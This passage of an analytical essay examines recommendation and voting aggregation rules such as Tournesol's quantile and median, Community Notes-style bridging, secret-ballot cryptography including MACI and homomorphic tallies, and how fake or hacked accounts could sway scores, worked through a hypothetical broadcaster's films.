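Readers who consult *Solidago* should know that its formula for this loss has the two factors the wrong way round. Taken literally, it gives full strength to the people who score a video above the result and a quarter to those who score it below, which produces the 80% quantile. The accompanying text says that the setting favours videos that are "consensually good", and the proof gives full weight to the people below, so the 20% quantile is clearly what Hoang and colleagues intended. The difference matters a great deal for the three wind farm films:

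| Film | Regularised median | 20% quantile, as intended | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign film for the wind farm | 2 | −2.5 | 3 |
| Campaign film against it | −1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Neutral explainer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The intended rule ranks the explainer first. The printed formula gives a high score to any film that a fifth of the voters love, so it ranks the explainer last. Anyone rebuilding the rule from the paper would need to swap the two factors.

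Hoang and colleagues tried quantiles from 10% to 80% on 484 Tournesol videos, each with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten people. The videos that fell furthest in the ranking when the quantile was lowered were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat, as expected. This confirms that lowering the quantile demotes divisive videos, but not that viewers on both sides liked the videos that replaced them. The simulations of dishonest users don't show this either, because they used the regularised median.

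The quarter weight also makes unknown videos harder to promote, for both attackers and honest enthusiasts. A video needs a little over eight units of voting right to reach Tournesol's recommendation threshold, instead of a little over two.

### Giving a minority a veto

The same asymmetry helps an attacker who wants to lower an item's score. Fifty fully trusted residents gave the hospital documentary a 1, and under the regularised median an attacker with 7 units of voting right could not change that score. Under the 20% quantile, the residents' upward pull is only 12.5 against the attacker's downward pull of 7, so the score falls to 0.55. With 12.5 units, a fifth of the total voting right, the attacker could bring it down to 0.

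Defenders of bridging can reply that the veto covers only promotion. A blocked video stays in the catalogue, and a post without a note stays on X. They can add that majority rule also gives the majority a veto, which it can use on every question. This defence is persuasive for a front page, where dozens of other videos can take a blocked video's place. It is weaker for Community Notes, because blocking a note on a false post leaves the post unchallenged.

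Selvam and colleagues point out that faking agreement between opposed camps is harder than faking a large number of votes. Requiring such agreement is a good defence against attackers who want to publish something, but it doesn't help against those who want to block something, since they only need to supply disagreement.

The broadcaster could limit the problem by choosing a less extreme quantile. At 35%, upward pulls have 54% of full strength. The attacker's 7 units would then have no effect on the documentary, while the forty villagers could still keep the wind farm campaign film at −0.8. But an honest minority of 30% would also lose its veto. Any quantile that protects an honest minority gives the same power to a dishonest one of equal size, so the choice should depend on how well the earlier checks keep attackers out.

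### Which division the method looks for

Community Notes and Polis reward agreement between groups that an algorithm identifies, and dividing people differently can change the winner. Suppose 80 of the broadcaster's 100 residents are under 50, and age is spread evenly between town and villages. All the younger residents approve of a film about nightlife, and none of the older ones do. If the algorithm divides people into townspeople and villagers, the film has 80% approval in both groups and a Polis score of 0.64. If it divides them by age, the film scores 0. A cookery programme with 70% approval in every group would score 0.49 either way, so it would beat the film only under the division by age.

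X's model has one number for each person's viewpoint, so it can represent only one line of division. *Two Fault Lines* quotes X's explanation that using a single number avoids overfitting, which means mistaking random patterns in sparse data for real divisions. X expects to add more numbers as its data grow. Until then, the model gives little protection to people who disagree along a second line, such as age in a country where most arguments are about party. A defender can answer that the strongest division is the one most likely to cause serious conflict on a platform, and that handling it well is better than ignoring every division.

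Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions at once. Each statement splits the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. Their method measures how well a statement bridges each split, then averages the results. One version amounts to taking every pair of people who approve of the statement, measuring how often the two disagree about other statements, and adding up the disagreement. A statement scores well if many people who agree on little else approve of it.

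On data from French presidential elections and Polis, their scores changed much less than Polis's own when votes were missing. This is an advantage on platforms where each person votes on a small sample of statements. But the average still depends on which statements people submit. If participants submit fifty statements about the wind farm and two about services for older people, the division over the wind farm will dominate the score.

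Tournesol's quantile avoids this difficulty because it uses only the scores for the video being rated. But it doesn't distinguish a community with a shared objection from unconnected people who dislike the video, and it doesn't protect a group that is too small. If the villagers made up 150 of 1,000 voters instead of 40 of 100, the campaign film for the wind farm would get a 3 and beat the explainer, however strongly the villagers objected. Community Notes could still protect a group of that size if it formed one of the two camps.

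### True claims that one side rejects

Suppose a false rumour that wind turbines cause heart disease spreads through the villages, and the broadcaster makes an accurate film to correct it. The townspeople give the film 3 and the villagers give it −5. The campaign film received the same scores, so every rule in this section treats the two films alike. The villagers can block the correction, even though they need it most.

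Supporters of bridging can point out that a correction does little good if its audience distrusts the source. Selvam and colleagues cite evidence that Community Notes increase trust in fact-checking, and Truong and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary people were about as accurate as professionals at judging facts. The rule also gives authors a reason to write in a way the other side will accept. A film that interviews the villages' own doctor might persuade people whom a mocking film would only annoy.

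That helps when people object to the tone of a correction. When they reject the fact itself, no rewording will satisfy them, and a vaguer film that doesn't address the rumour will get a higher bridging score. So it seems a mistake to use bridging as a test of accuracy, which is close to what Community Notes does. The broadcaster could instead score accuracy separately, as Tournesol did in 2021, and use the low quantile only to decide what to promote. The film about heart disease might still miss the front page, but a villager who searched for the rumour would find the film and its high accuracy score.

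## Keeping ballots secret while proving the count

A villager who wants to mark down the wind farm company's film may work for that company. If the site publishes her scores, she may decide to give the film a 3, and no later calculation can recover what she really thinks. Protecting her involves four separate requirements:

- Ballot secrecy: nobody else learns how she voted, including the organisers.
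- No receipts: she can't prove her vote to someone who wants to buy it, even if she would like to.
- Verifiability: anyone can check the count.
- Safe results: nobody can work out her vote from the published results.

Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, point out that putting a name on every ballot makes the count easy to check but removes secrecy. They split verifiability into two parts. *Individual verifiability* lets a voter check that the system collected her ballot, and *universal verifiability* lets anyone check that the result matches the ballots collected.

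Polling stations use physical means to keep ballots secret and the count open to checking. In 1856 the Australian colonies began giving voters identical ballot papers to mark in a private booth. Before that, each party could print its own ballots, whose size and style revealed how a person had voted. Observers can also watch the ballot box. A voting website has no physical box, so it relies on cryptography. *Confidential aggregation* means computing a combined result without revealing the individual inputs.

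### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed a method for phones that jointly train a model on private text messages. It can also add up votes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Eva score a film 3, 5 and 1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to her score and the other subtracts. They keep only the last two digits of every result:

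| Resident | Score | Shared by Ana and Ben | Shared by Ana and Eva | Shared by Ben and Eva | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | +40 | +75 | – | 18 |
| Ben | 5 | −40 | – | +20 | 85 |
| Eva | 1 | – | −75 | −20 | 6 |

The site adds 18, 85 and 6 to get 109, or 09, which is the true total. In general, if $s_{uv}$ is the number that participants $u$ and $v$ share, participant $u$ sends

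$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{uv} - \sum_{v<u} s_{vu} \pmod R.$$

Each $y_u$ looks random on its own, but every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum.

If Eva's phone loses its connection, her masks no longer cancel, and Ana's and Ben's numbers add up to 03 instead of 8. To allow for this, each phone splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives them to the others. A set number of phones can rebuild the key, while any smaller group learns nothing from its shares. The site can then remove Eva's masks. But if her number was only late, the site could also remove the masks from it and read her score. Each phone therefore adds a second mask of its own. The others help remove Eva's shared masks if she dropped out, or her own mask if her number arrived, but never both.

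When about a thousand users each sent a million small numbers, the method transmitted 1.73 times as much data as sending the numbers openly. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the shared masks as a major bottleneck when there are many users.

Fake accounts threaten secrecy as well as the result. If the site invented 999 of 1,000 participants, it could subtract the fake scores from the total to learn the real person's score. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a key registry that prevents the site from impersonating people. Their method doesn't let outsiders check the total the site announces.

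### Adding up encrypted votes

*Additively homomorphic* encryption lets anyone add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Keeler and Smyth illustrate it with a form of ElGamal encryption, which the voting system Helios uses. The example below uses their keys for a yes-or-no vote on promoting the documentary. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The private key is 6 and the public key is $5^6 = 8$. To encrypt a vote $m$, a phone picks a random number $r$ and publishes the pair

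$$(5^r,\; 5^m \times 8^r).$$

| Vote | Random $r$ | Encrypted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Yes ($m=1$) | 3 | (10, 7) |
| Yes ($m=1$) | 5 | (20, 11) |
| No ($m=0$) | 2 | (2, 18) |
| All three multiplied | – | (9, 6) |

The two yes votes look different, so nobody can match votes by comparing them. Anyone can multiply the pairs to get (9, 6). The key holder raises 9 to the power of 6, which gives 3, and divides 6 by 3 to get 2. Since $5^2$ is also 2, there were two yes votes. Real systems use far larger numbers.

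Anyone who holds the whole private key can also decrypt each vote separately. The broadcaster could split the key among five trustees so that at least three of them are needed to decrypt anything. In *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025), the people who hold the shares publish a zero-knowledge proof that they decrypted the total correctly. Each voter can find her encrypted ballot on a public list, and anyone can multiply the encrypted ballots together and check the proofs. This keeps ballots secret as long as no three trustees collude, and it provides both kinds of verifiability.

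This method allows unequal voting rights. Multiplying together $w$ copies of an encrypted vote counts it $w$ times. *Privocracy* (2026) instead computes weighted totals from secret shares.

An attacker can also copy a vote he can't read. He multiplies Ana's encrypted ballot by an encrypted 0, so that it looks new, and submits it from fifty accounts. He can then work out how she voted from the jump in the total. Keeler and Smyth therefore require ballots that nobody can turn into related ballots. Voters can attach a proof that they know the vote inside, which the attacker can't do for Ana's ballot. Because a public list lasts a long time, a future quantum computer could also decrypt every ElGamal vote on it.

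### When the total gives a vote away

Suppose the site reports at noon that 41 of 50 residents support the documentary. Ana votes at 12:05, and the figure changes to 42 of 51. Anyone who knows when she voted can tell that she supported it, even though the encryption worked. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) states that its method protects inputs except for what the result reveals. For more protection, it suggests that participants add random noise before encrypting.

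*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how much such noise protects people. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of votes that differ only in whether one person took part. A publishing method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Ana's participation can make any result at most 65% more likely. One person changes a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a *Laplace distribution* with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ satisfies the condition. Here the average is two votes, which hardly matters among thousands of voters but can obscure the result when only three people vote.

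Publishing counts repeatedly weakens privacy, because an observer can average out the noise. Under the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values of the separate counts add up. A site that published a new count every day for a year and wanted a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would need to add noise with an average size of 730 votes to each count.

Limiting each participant's influence reduces the noise needed to protect privacy. When a participant with a full voting right joins or leaves, Tournesol's regularised median moves by at most 0.1, so noise with an average size of 0.2 would give $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for one video. This assumes that everyone else's scores and voting rights stay fixed, which isn't true of the whole pipeline. Protecting all of someone's judgements on a hundred videos would take a hundred times as much noise and make the scores useless, so a site could realistically promise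 to hide a single judgement but not a person's whole record.

Another option is to publish less. *Kryvos* is a voting system that can prove a result without revealing the full tally. The broadcaster could similarly announce which ten videos made the front page and keep the scores secret.

### Robust rules need to see what encryption hides

Secure aggregation masks each score, so a malicious one looks as random as an honest one. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes how this lets an attacker submit any erroneous values. If an attacker sends −101 to drag down the documentary's average, the site can't tell who did it. The regularised median would stop this attack, but to apply it the site would have to know whether each score lies above or below the result.

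One remedy is a *validity proof*, a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies within an agreed range. In *Prio* (2017), by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh, each phone splits its number among several servers, which check the proof together. The number stays secret if at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if all of them are. *Masquerade* publishes sealed versions of the inputs, known as commitments, so that outsiders can check the result too.

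Many organisations would struggle to find independent partners to run extra servers, so *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses only one. The paper compares it with earlier single-server systems. EIFFeL needs four rounds of messages, but each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants. RoFL takes six rounds and has to abandon the calculation when it detects a cheat. ACORN-robust can continue, but needs 9 to 13 rounds for a thousand participants. Armadillo can also continue, and needs three rounds.

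Using fewer rounds saves time because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. Armadillo computed a sum up to 8.9 times as fast as ACORN-robust, although each participant did about 1.6 times as much computation. The tests assumed that at most 5% of participants were malicious, but an open site can have a much larger share. The attacker had 1,001 of the 1,051 accounts that judged the documentary. Armadillo also requires the server to follow the protocol, though it may try to learn the votes.

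Limiting scores to a range, such as −5 to 5, still doesn't protect a video that only the attacker has judged. The broadcaster could fix this by adding fifty fictitious voters who always report 0:

$$m = \frac{\sum_n w_n x_n}{50 + \sum_n w_n}.$$

A participant has the most effect when nobody else has voted, and even then can move the result by at most 5/50, or 0.1, per unit of voting right. This is the same Lipschitz guarantee as Tournesol's median provides, and the method requires only two sums. But it is much less resistant to a malicious minority than the median. If fifty residents score the documentary 1 and an attacker uses 7 units of voting right to score it −5, the result is 0.14, while the regularised median stays at 1.

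Computing the median takes more work. Instead of one score, each resident's phone could send hidden answers to a thousand questions such as "Is your score above 1.25?", one for every hundredth of a point between −5 and 5. A validity proof would show that the answers are consistent. The weighted totals of these answers then determine the regularised median. A score of −101 has no more effect than −5, because both produce a "no" to every question.

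If the trustees decrypted all thousand totals, they would reveal how the scores were distributed, which on a video with three judges is nearly the same as revealing the judgements. They can avoid this through *multiparty computation*, in which several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can read. They test whether the result is above 0, then whether it is above 2.5 or −2.5, depending on the first answer, and continue halving the range. Ten tests narrow the result down to about a hundredth of a point. Gagan Aggarwal, Nina Mishra and Benny Pinkas described such a search for the median in 2004. Anyone who knows the final result could work out the answer to each test, so the search reveals nothing extra.

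For a thousand videos, each resident would send a million answers. With 16-bit numbers and the overhead that Bonawitz and colleagues measured, that is about 3.5 megabytes before any proofs. A phone can send this much for an occasional vote, but the proofs and the trustees' comparisons would require additional computing resources.

Putting people on a common scale is harder still, because Mehestan compares pairs of people's scores. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* uses two servers, which must not collude, to run robust rules based on the distances between inputs. This method reveals some information about how similar the inputs are. The paper describes the leak as marginal for large neural networks, but it would be serious for a single score per person. Someone who knew all the distances between residents' scores for one film could place everyone on a line, and would then only have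 to work out where zero was and which end was high.

### Votes that a buyer cannot check

A public list of encrypted votes can help a vote buyer. If Ben tells Carl, the attacker, that he voted yes with $r = 3$, Carl can recompute (10, 7) and find it on the list. Keeler and Smyth call a system *receipt-free* if a voter can't construct such proof for anyone. *Coercion resistance* is stronger, because it also covers a buyer or bully who takes part while the person votes. It is difficult even to define, and Keeler and Smyth report that a survey of four prominent definitions found only one suitable.

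Vitalik Buterin's 2019 proposal, *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, or MACI, lets Ben cheat the buyer:

1. Ben registers a public key after an identity check.
2. He signs his vote, encrypts it so that only a *coordinator* can read it, and posts it on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly alter.
3. He can also post an encrypted message that replaces his key, after which votes signed with the old key don't count.
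4. When voting ends, the coordinator decrypts the messages, calculates the result and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rules.

Ben can still show Carl what one of his messages contains. But he can't prove that he hadn't changed his key before sending it, in which case the vote wouldn't count.

If the coordinator processed messages in the order they arrived, Carl could make Ben switch to a key that Carl controlled, and Ben couldn't undo the change. *MACI Key Change*, by PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops the system, explains that the coordinator now works backwards from the last message. If Ben votes again with his original key after Carl has used the new one, Ben's vote counts and Carl's doesn't, so Carl would have to watch Ben until voting closed to prevent this.

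A buyer might pay sellers to install a camera or other monitor, as a reader suggested in the discussion of the original proposal. The reply was that stopping purely online attacks gives most of the benefit, and that a seller could always vote from another computer. This is a fair answer for small bribes, but it wouldn't help someone whose abusive husband watches her vote. The proposal also doesn't solve the case where a seller's key is held in hardware that allows changes to it only on the buyer's terms.

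MACI's main weakness is the coordinator. Its team lead, ctrlc03 (2025), acknowledges in *2025 High Level Roadmap and recap* that the coordinator sees every vote and could collude with vote buyers. The coordinator can also withhold a result they dislike, but can't announce a false one without a valid proof. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposed hiding which registered person cast each vote, and the team later gave voters a fresh, unlinked key for each poll.

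PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* (2026) still describes MACI as relying on a single trusted coordinator. It gives MACI a "yes" for coercion resistance, but defines that term as receipt-freeness. Submitting 89 messages uses about 2.8 million gas (the unit of computation Ethereum charges for), or about 31,000 per message. PSE considers this prohibitively expensive on Ethereum's main network but relatively cheap on the networks built on top of it.

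MACI avoids the conflict between secrecy and robust rules because its coordinator can read the votes. The coordinator could apply the regularised median, or any other rule, and prove that the result was correct. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) proposes using *trusted hardware* for that job. This is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. The chip takes in encrypted votes, outputs the result, and signs a statement of which program it ran.

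Trusted hardware is probably the most practical way to run a complicated pipeline on secret votes. But residents have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker may be able to infer votes from the chip's timing, power use or memory access. ctrlc03 lists trusted hardware as one way to limit the coordinator's power, but concludes that truly decentralising the role requires multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption.

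### Opinions that never stop arriving

Unlike an election, a recommendation site has no closing time and updates its scores while people are still judging videos. *Privacy Preserving Opinion Aggregation* (2026) describes a protocol for this case that needs no central authority. Randomly chosen parties, who have incentives to do their part, take turns decrypting combined votes, and the protocol publishes partial tallies along the way. It combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing to provide vote privacy, individual and public verifiability, and a guarantee that counting continues. A 2022 preprint of the same name describes an earlier version.

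The protocol deliberately leaves out coercion resistance, on the grounds that social media don't need the strict protections of government elections. That is reasonable for a cookery programme, but less so for a film about a wind farm worth millions. Partial tallies can also expose individual votes, as with Ana's vote at five past twelve. If only one person votes between two tallies, subtracting the first from the second reveals that vote, so a site would need to wait for a large enough batch of votes or add noise.

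A site that predicts residents' opinions has even more to protect, because a learned profile can reveal views a resident never stated. Brabant, Pereira and Méaux (2022), in *Homomorphic Encryption for Privacy-Friendly Augmented Democracy*, designed "avatars" that keep each citizen's profile on their own device. The system publishes a list of numbers describing each political question, and the device combines that list with the profile to predict the citizen's answer, which the citizen can confirm or change.

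Keeping answers secret is harder when someone adds a question, because the system has to learn the question's description from real people's answers. A random sample of citizens encrypt their profiles and answers. One organisation fits the description to the encrypted data, and another holds the decryption key. The first hides the result behind a random mask before the second decrypts it, and only the citizens can remove the mask. Secrecy fails if the two organisations collude. In the version where participants stay online, malicious participants could still try to infer whose data the system used.

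Brabant and colleagues tested the idea on answers to 53 questions from a Swiss voting-advice website. They used 1,280 of the 22,466 people in the data and encryption settings too weak for real use, and they warn that their timings don't reflect a real system. The study shows that the calculation is possible, but not that it would be practical for a country or even a broadcaster to run.

### Private judgements on Tournesol

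Solidago takes a much simpler approach. Participants choose whether to judge each video publicly or privately, and private judgements count half as much. Hoang and colleagues intend the private option for people who recommend videos criticising a government, an employer or a colleague. The platform still processes private judgements, so its operators have to be trustworthy.

Hoang and colleagues also state that the displayed scores aren't differentially private. Suppose thirty fully trusted residents publicly give a film 5, so its regularised median is 3. If the site shows 2.95, anyone who reruns the open code on the public judgements can work out that a fully trusted participant has privately marked the film down.

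Halving the weight of private judgments does little to limit the attacker's influence. His 1,001 untrusted accounts share a fixed allowance, which is 7 units when fifty fully trusted residents judge the documentary publicly. Judging privately halves each account's weight but doubles the minimum voting right, so his total is still 7. If the fifty residents judge privately, their total falls from 50 to 25. The rule therefore mainly reduces the influence of trusted people with something to fear, such as a nurse who judges a documentary about her own hospital.

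The table compares the designs on the first three requirements:

| Design | Secret from the organisers | No receipt for a buyer | Anyone can check the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked sums | Yes, with enough honest participants | No | No |
| Encrypted tally with trustees | Yes, unless enough trustees collude | No | Yes |
| Armadillo | Yes, if the server follows the protocol | No | No |
| MACI | No, the coordinator reads the votes | Yes, if the coordinator is honest | Yes |
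| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the chip is secure | Depends on the voting method | Through the chip's signed statement |
| *Privacy Preserving Opinion Aggregation* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Citizen avatars | Yes, unless the two organisations collude | No | No |
| Solidago's private judgements | No | No | Only the public part |

None of them fully meets the fourth requirement, safe results, without added noise. But noise makes the count harder to check, because a dishonest organiser could blame it for a false result. So the trustees would have to generate the noise together and prove they had done so correctly.

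Secrecy has drawbacks even when the cryptography works. PSE lists arguments for and against secret voting in DAOs. Public votes let people follow the apparent winner, punish those who disagree and check that a bribe has worked. They also let large holders wait until the last minute and then overturn the result. But public votes also save busy voters time by showing them how an expert they trust has voted. In 2024, members of the lending platform Compound urged each other to vote against a malicious proposal while voting was still open. PSE considers this an edge case that counts for little against private voting, though PSE itself builds private voting systems. For an open site, the strongest argument against secrecy is that public judgements let volunteers look for groups of accounts that vote together.

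That argument supports stronger identity checks for people who judge privately, and perhaps full weight for the judgments of those who pass. A resident with a personhood credential could judge the hospital documentary privately without helping a thousand fake accounts go undetected. PSE would have delegates vote openly, as elected representatives do, so that the people they represent can see how they voted. The same reasoning applies to the hundred participants who set Tournesol's scale.

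## Testing the whole pipeline against attack

Hoang and colleagues wanted to limit each person's effect on Tournesol's scores, however many accounts that person opens. They proved separate limits for several stages of the pipeline, but these don't by themselves guarantee a limit for the whole, because each stage feeds the next and an attacker can interfere at several stages at once.

### The broadcaster's attack from start to finish

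Suppose the broadcaster adopts the default settings in Tournesol's *Pipeline*, part of the project's technical documentation. The attacker then uses a thousand accounts without vouches to mark down an obscure film that nobody has judged yet.

1. Trust: no chain of vouches leads to the accounts, so each has a trust score of 0.
2. Voting rights: when none of a video's judges has any trust, the allowance for untrusted accounts is 2. The thousand accounts get 0.002 each, and a million accounts would share the same 2.
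3. Preference learning and scaling: the attacker compares the film unfavourably with many others, so each account's score for it is well below zero.
4. Aggregation: with $L = 0.1$, two units of voting right can move the film by at most 0.2, so it falls from 0 to −0.2.
5. Display: the last stage turns a score of $x$ into $100x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, and −0.2 becomes about −20.

If he praises the film instead, the 20% quantile gives his accounts a quarter of their strength. The film's score reaches only 0.05, which is displayed as 5.

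Now add Carl's vouched account. Pretrusted accounts start at 0.8 under the default settings, so Carl's trust is about 0.012, slightly less than when Ana started at 1. His vouches can create at most four times his own trust, which gives him and his fakes at most 0.06 between them. A pretrusted account that he hacked would be worth far more:

| What the attacker controls, besides any number of fakes | Total trust, at most | Voting right, at most | Lowest displayed score | Highest displayed score |
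|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | −20 | 5 |
| Carl's vouched account | 0.06 | 2.07 | −20 | 5 |
| One hacked pretrusted account | 4 | 6.4 | −54 | 16 |
| Two hacked pretrusted accounts | 8 | 10.8 | −73 | 26 |

Ben's careless vouch barely helps the attacker, but one stolen university password more than triples the attacker's voting right. If the site recommends only films that score at least 20, the threshold Tournesol used in 2023, the attacker needs two stolen university passwords to get an unknown film recommended.

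Twenty points is a lot on this scale. In *Tournesol (English)*, a discussion group on the social network Lemmy, a user reported that a video with a score of 37 ranked 209th out of 11,683 English-language videos. The same user had compared about 200 videos, roughly half of which nobody else had compared. This is one enthusiast's account, but it suggests that videos judged by only one person are common.

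### What the simple sum leaves out

The limit of 0.2 holds only if nobody else has judged the film. Suppose two newcomers without vouches have already praised it. Each has a full voting right, and together they have raised the film to 0.05. When the attacker's accounts arrive, they take nearly all of the newcomers' share of the allowance, and the film drops to −0.2, a fall of 0.25. Under the regularised median, the film would have fallen from 0.2 to −0.2, twice as far as the simple sum allows.

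A corrected limit is easy to work out if everyone's scores stay fixed. Let $T$ be the total trust of a film's judges. Empty accounts can gain at most $2 + 0.1T$ units of voting right, and can take at most the same amount from other people. Under the 20% quantile, one of these two changes acts at full strength and the other at a quarter, so the film moves by at most

$$1.25 \times 0.1 \times (2 + 0.1\,T) = 0.25 + 0.0125\,T.$$

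For the hospital documentary, suppose the fifty residents who gave it a 1 are all pretrusted at 0.8, which makes $T = 40$ and the limit 0.75. Before the attack, the allowance raises their total voting rights from 40 to 46. The attacker's empty accounts then take the whole allowance of 6. The residents pull the score up with a quarter of 40, or 10, and the attacker pulls it down with 6, so it falls from 1 to 0.4. The displayed score drops from 71 to 37, and the attacker needs no hacked accounts or dishonest vouches. Under the median, the displayed score would have stayed at 71.

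Preference learning adds no further opening, because Tournesol calculates each participant's scores from that participant's comparisons alone. The three adjustments that follow do:

- Scaling: the trusted participants who set the scale affect how far everyone else's scores stretch and shift. Carl's accounts have too little trust to join them. But someone who hacked a pretrusted account could use it to lift four fakes above the required trust of 0.1, which would give him five of the hundred places if the accounts were active enough.
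- Zero point: the site subtracts one amount from everybody's scores, so an error in that amount affects videos that the attacker has never judged.
- Standardisation: the site divides all scores by a measure of their spread. If an attack doubled that measure, everyone's scores would halve.

These effects depend on how many people have judged a video. When few have, the result depends mainly on how much voting right lies on each side of the result, so halving everyone's scores would change little. When hundreds have, halving the scores would roughly halve the result. Hoang and colleagues have no bound that covers these adjustments and the votes together. Tournesol also runs the pipeline separately for each question, so empty accounts get a new allowance when they judge whether the same video is reliable.

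### Simulated attackers

In *Solidago*, Hoang and colleagues ran the pipeline on artificial data, with 30 users and 50 entities in each run. They repeated each setting with 100 random seeds so that the results would not depend on a single draw. Untrustworthy users scored entities the opposite way to honest users. The researchers varied the share of honest users and tried four values of $L$.

A looser limit gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, but a stricter one worked better when many were not. The best limit therefore depends on how many attackers get past the earlier checks, which a site can't observe directly.

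The test was easier than a real attack in at least three ways. One is that every pretrusted user in the simulation was honest, which leaves out the hacked accounts in the last two rows of the table above, the most damaging ones. The broadcaster can't assume that a thousand university staff will all keep their passwords safe.

The simulated attackers also did not adapt to the defences. Scoring everything in reverse would do almost no damage to the scaling stage, which stretches other people's scales. Mehestan compares the sizes of people's gaps and ignores their signs, so exactly reversed scores still have gaps of the right size. A cleverer attacker could agree with honest users about most videos, qualify as one of the people who set the scale, and exaggerate only a few gaps. He could also target videos with few judges, or ones just above the recommendation threshold.

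The third problem is that the resilience test used the regularised median, while the live site uses the 20% quantile. Suppose 21 of 30 equally weighted users give an entity a 1 and the other nine, all attackers, mark it down. With full voting rights and $L = 0.1$, the median rule gives 1 and the quantile rule gives about −0.4. The quantile resists promotion better than the median does, so a new test could find better results for promotion and worse ones for suppression, neither of which the published experiment measures.

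The other experiment, on honest users who judge mostly good entities, showed the drawback of a very strict limit in the scaling stage. A resident who watches only excellent documentaries may give half of them negative scores, because she compares them only with each other. The site can correct this by using other people's judgements of the same films, but a very strict limit prevents most of the correction.

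The two experiments suggest that the broadcaster could allow more influence in scaling, where its participants are trusted, and keep the limit on votes strict. The software allows this because it has separate values of $L$ for scaling, the zero point, standardisation and aggregation, but Tournesol sets all four to 0.1. The change would help residents who watch only good films, but a hacked account among those who set the scale would do more harm. The broadcaster should simulate that attack first.

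Outsiders can help with such tests. Hoang and colleagues released a software package that includes both experiments, and anyone can rerun each with one command. Changing the settings only requires editing a text file. Testing new kinds of attackers would probably require new code, which the package's open licence permits.

### What the live platform adds

Tournesol has run under real conditions for years, unlike most designs of this kind. In August 2023 it had over 7,000 contributors, who had made 137,000 comparisons of 27,000 videos and were adding more than 2,000 a week. The 2024 paper reports over 10,000 users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. Tournesol still offers a browser extension that puts its recommendations on YouTube's home page, and still appeals for "a very large panel of citizens" in the extension's description.

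These figures work out to an average of 19 comparisons per user and, since each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video. But activity is very uneven, and only 484 videos, about 1.4% of the catalogue, have enough comparisons for the quantile test. For many of the rest, the score depends heavily on the allowance for untrusted accounts and the limit $L$, so these settings affect most of the catalogue more than they affect the famous videos.

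Years without a known disaster are weak evidence of security, because few people have had much to gain from attacking a platform this small. Changing a ranking that a few thousand people see is worth much less than changing what YouTube shows to everyone. If a large platform adopted the scores, the reward for an attack would grow immediately, while the number of honest judges on most videos would stay the same.

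Hoang and colleagues also report no user study, whereas WeBuildAI's researchers interviewed their participants. Nobody has published comparable evidence about whether Tournesol's contributors understand how their comparisons affect the scores, or whether its viewers end up better informed. The simulations don't test either of these things, because they measure how well the pipeline recovers preferences that the researchers made up.

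### Who chooses the settings

All the limits above depend on the list of trusted email domains. Tournesol's managers maintain and publish this list by hand, and in 2023 Hoang and colleagues left collaborative, secure governance of it to future work. A single bad entry could do more damage than any other setting. Suppose the managers trust a domain whose owner then creates 100 addresses. Together the accounts start with 80 units of trust, which gives them a voting right of 90 on a video nobody else has judged. They could raise its displayed score to 91, even under the 20% quantile. Other members could not stop this by refusing to vouch for the accounts, because the algorithm in Tournesol's *Trust propagation* never gives a pretrusted user less than 0.8.

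The numerical settings look more technical, but they also divide power between groups:

| Setting | Default | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Vouch decay, β | 0.8 | Trust reaches people further from vetted institutions, but a hacked account can create more of it |
| Influence limit, L | 0.1 | A smaller group can promote an obscure video, whether its members are honest or not |
| Quantile, α | 0.2 | A minority has to be larger to block a video |
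| Allowance for untrusted accounts | 2 + 0.1T | Newcomers count for more, and so do fake accounts |

If the broadcaster lowered β to 0.5, for example, a hacked account could create at most as much trust as it already had, instead of four times as much. But Ben's trust would fall from 0.11 to 0.07, even though his only mistake was vouching for Carl.

Designers usually pick such numbers themselves. The designers of the trust bonus in Stellar's grants programme, for example, set the factor that corresponds to β at 0.85 and expect to change the algorithm as they collect data. They also spread the starting trust evenly over all members. Even a choice that seems neutral, like this one, can decide who holds power. On an open site it would be a serious mistake, because each fake account would start with as much trust as a real person.

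If participants voted on the settings through the pipeline itself, an attacker who won one vote could weaken the rules for the next, for instance by adding his own domain to the trusted list. An honest majority could also vote away a minority's protection. In the dispute over the wind farm, sixty townspeople could vote to raise α to 0.5, and the forty villagers would lose the veto that the lower α gave them.

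Constitutions deal with this by making their own rules harder to change than ordinary laws. The broadcaster could require a two-thirds majority of verified residents, with no allowance for untrusted accounts, and a delay of several months before any change takes effect. The sixty townspeople could then not abolish the villagers' protection on their own. But such a rule also entrenches the original settings, which nobody voted for. The broadcaster could reduce this problem by having those settings expire after a year unless residents approve them.

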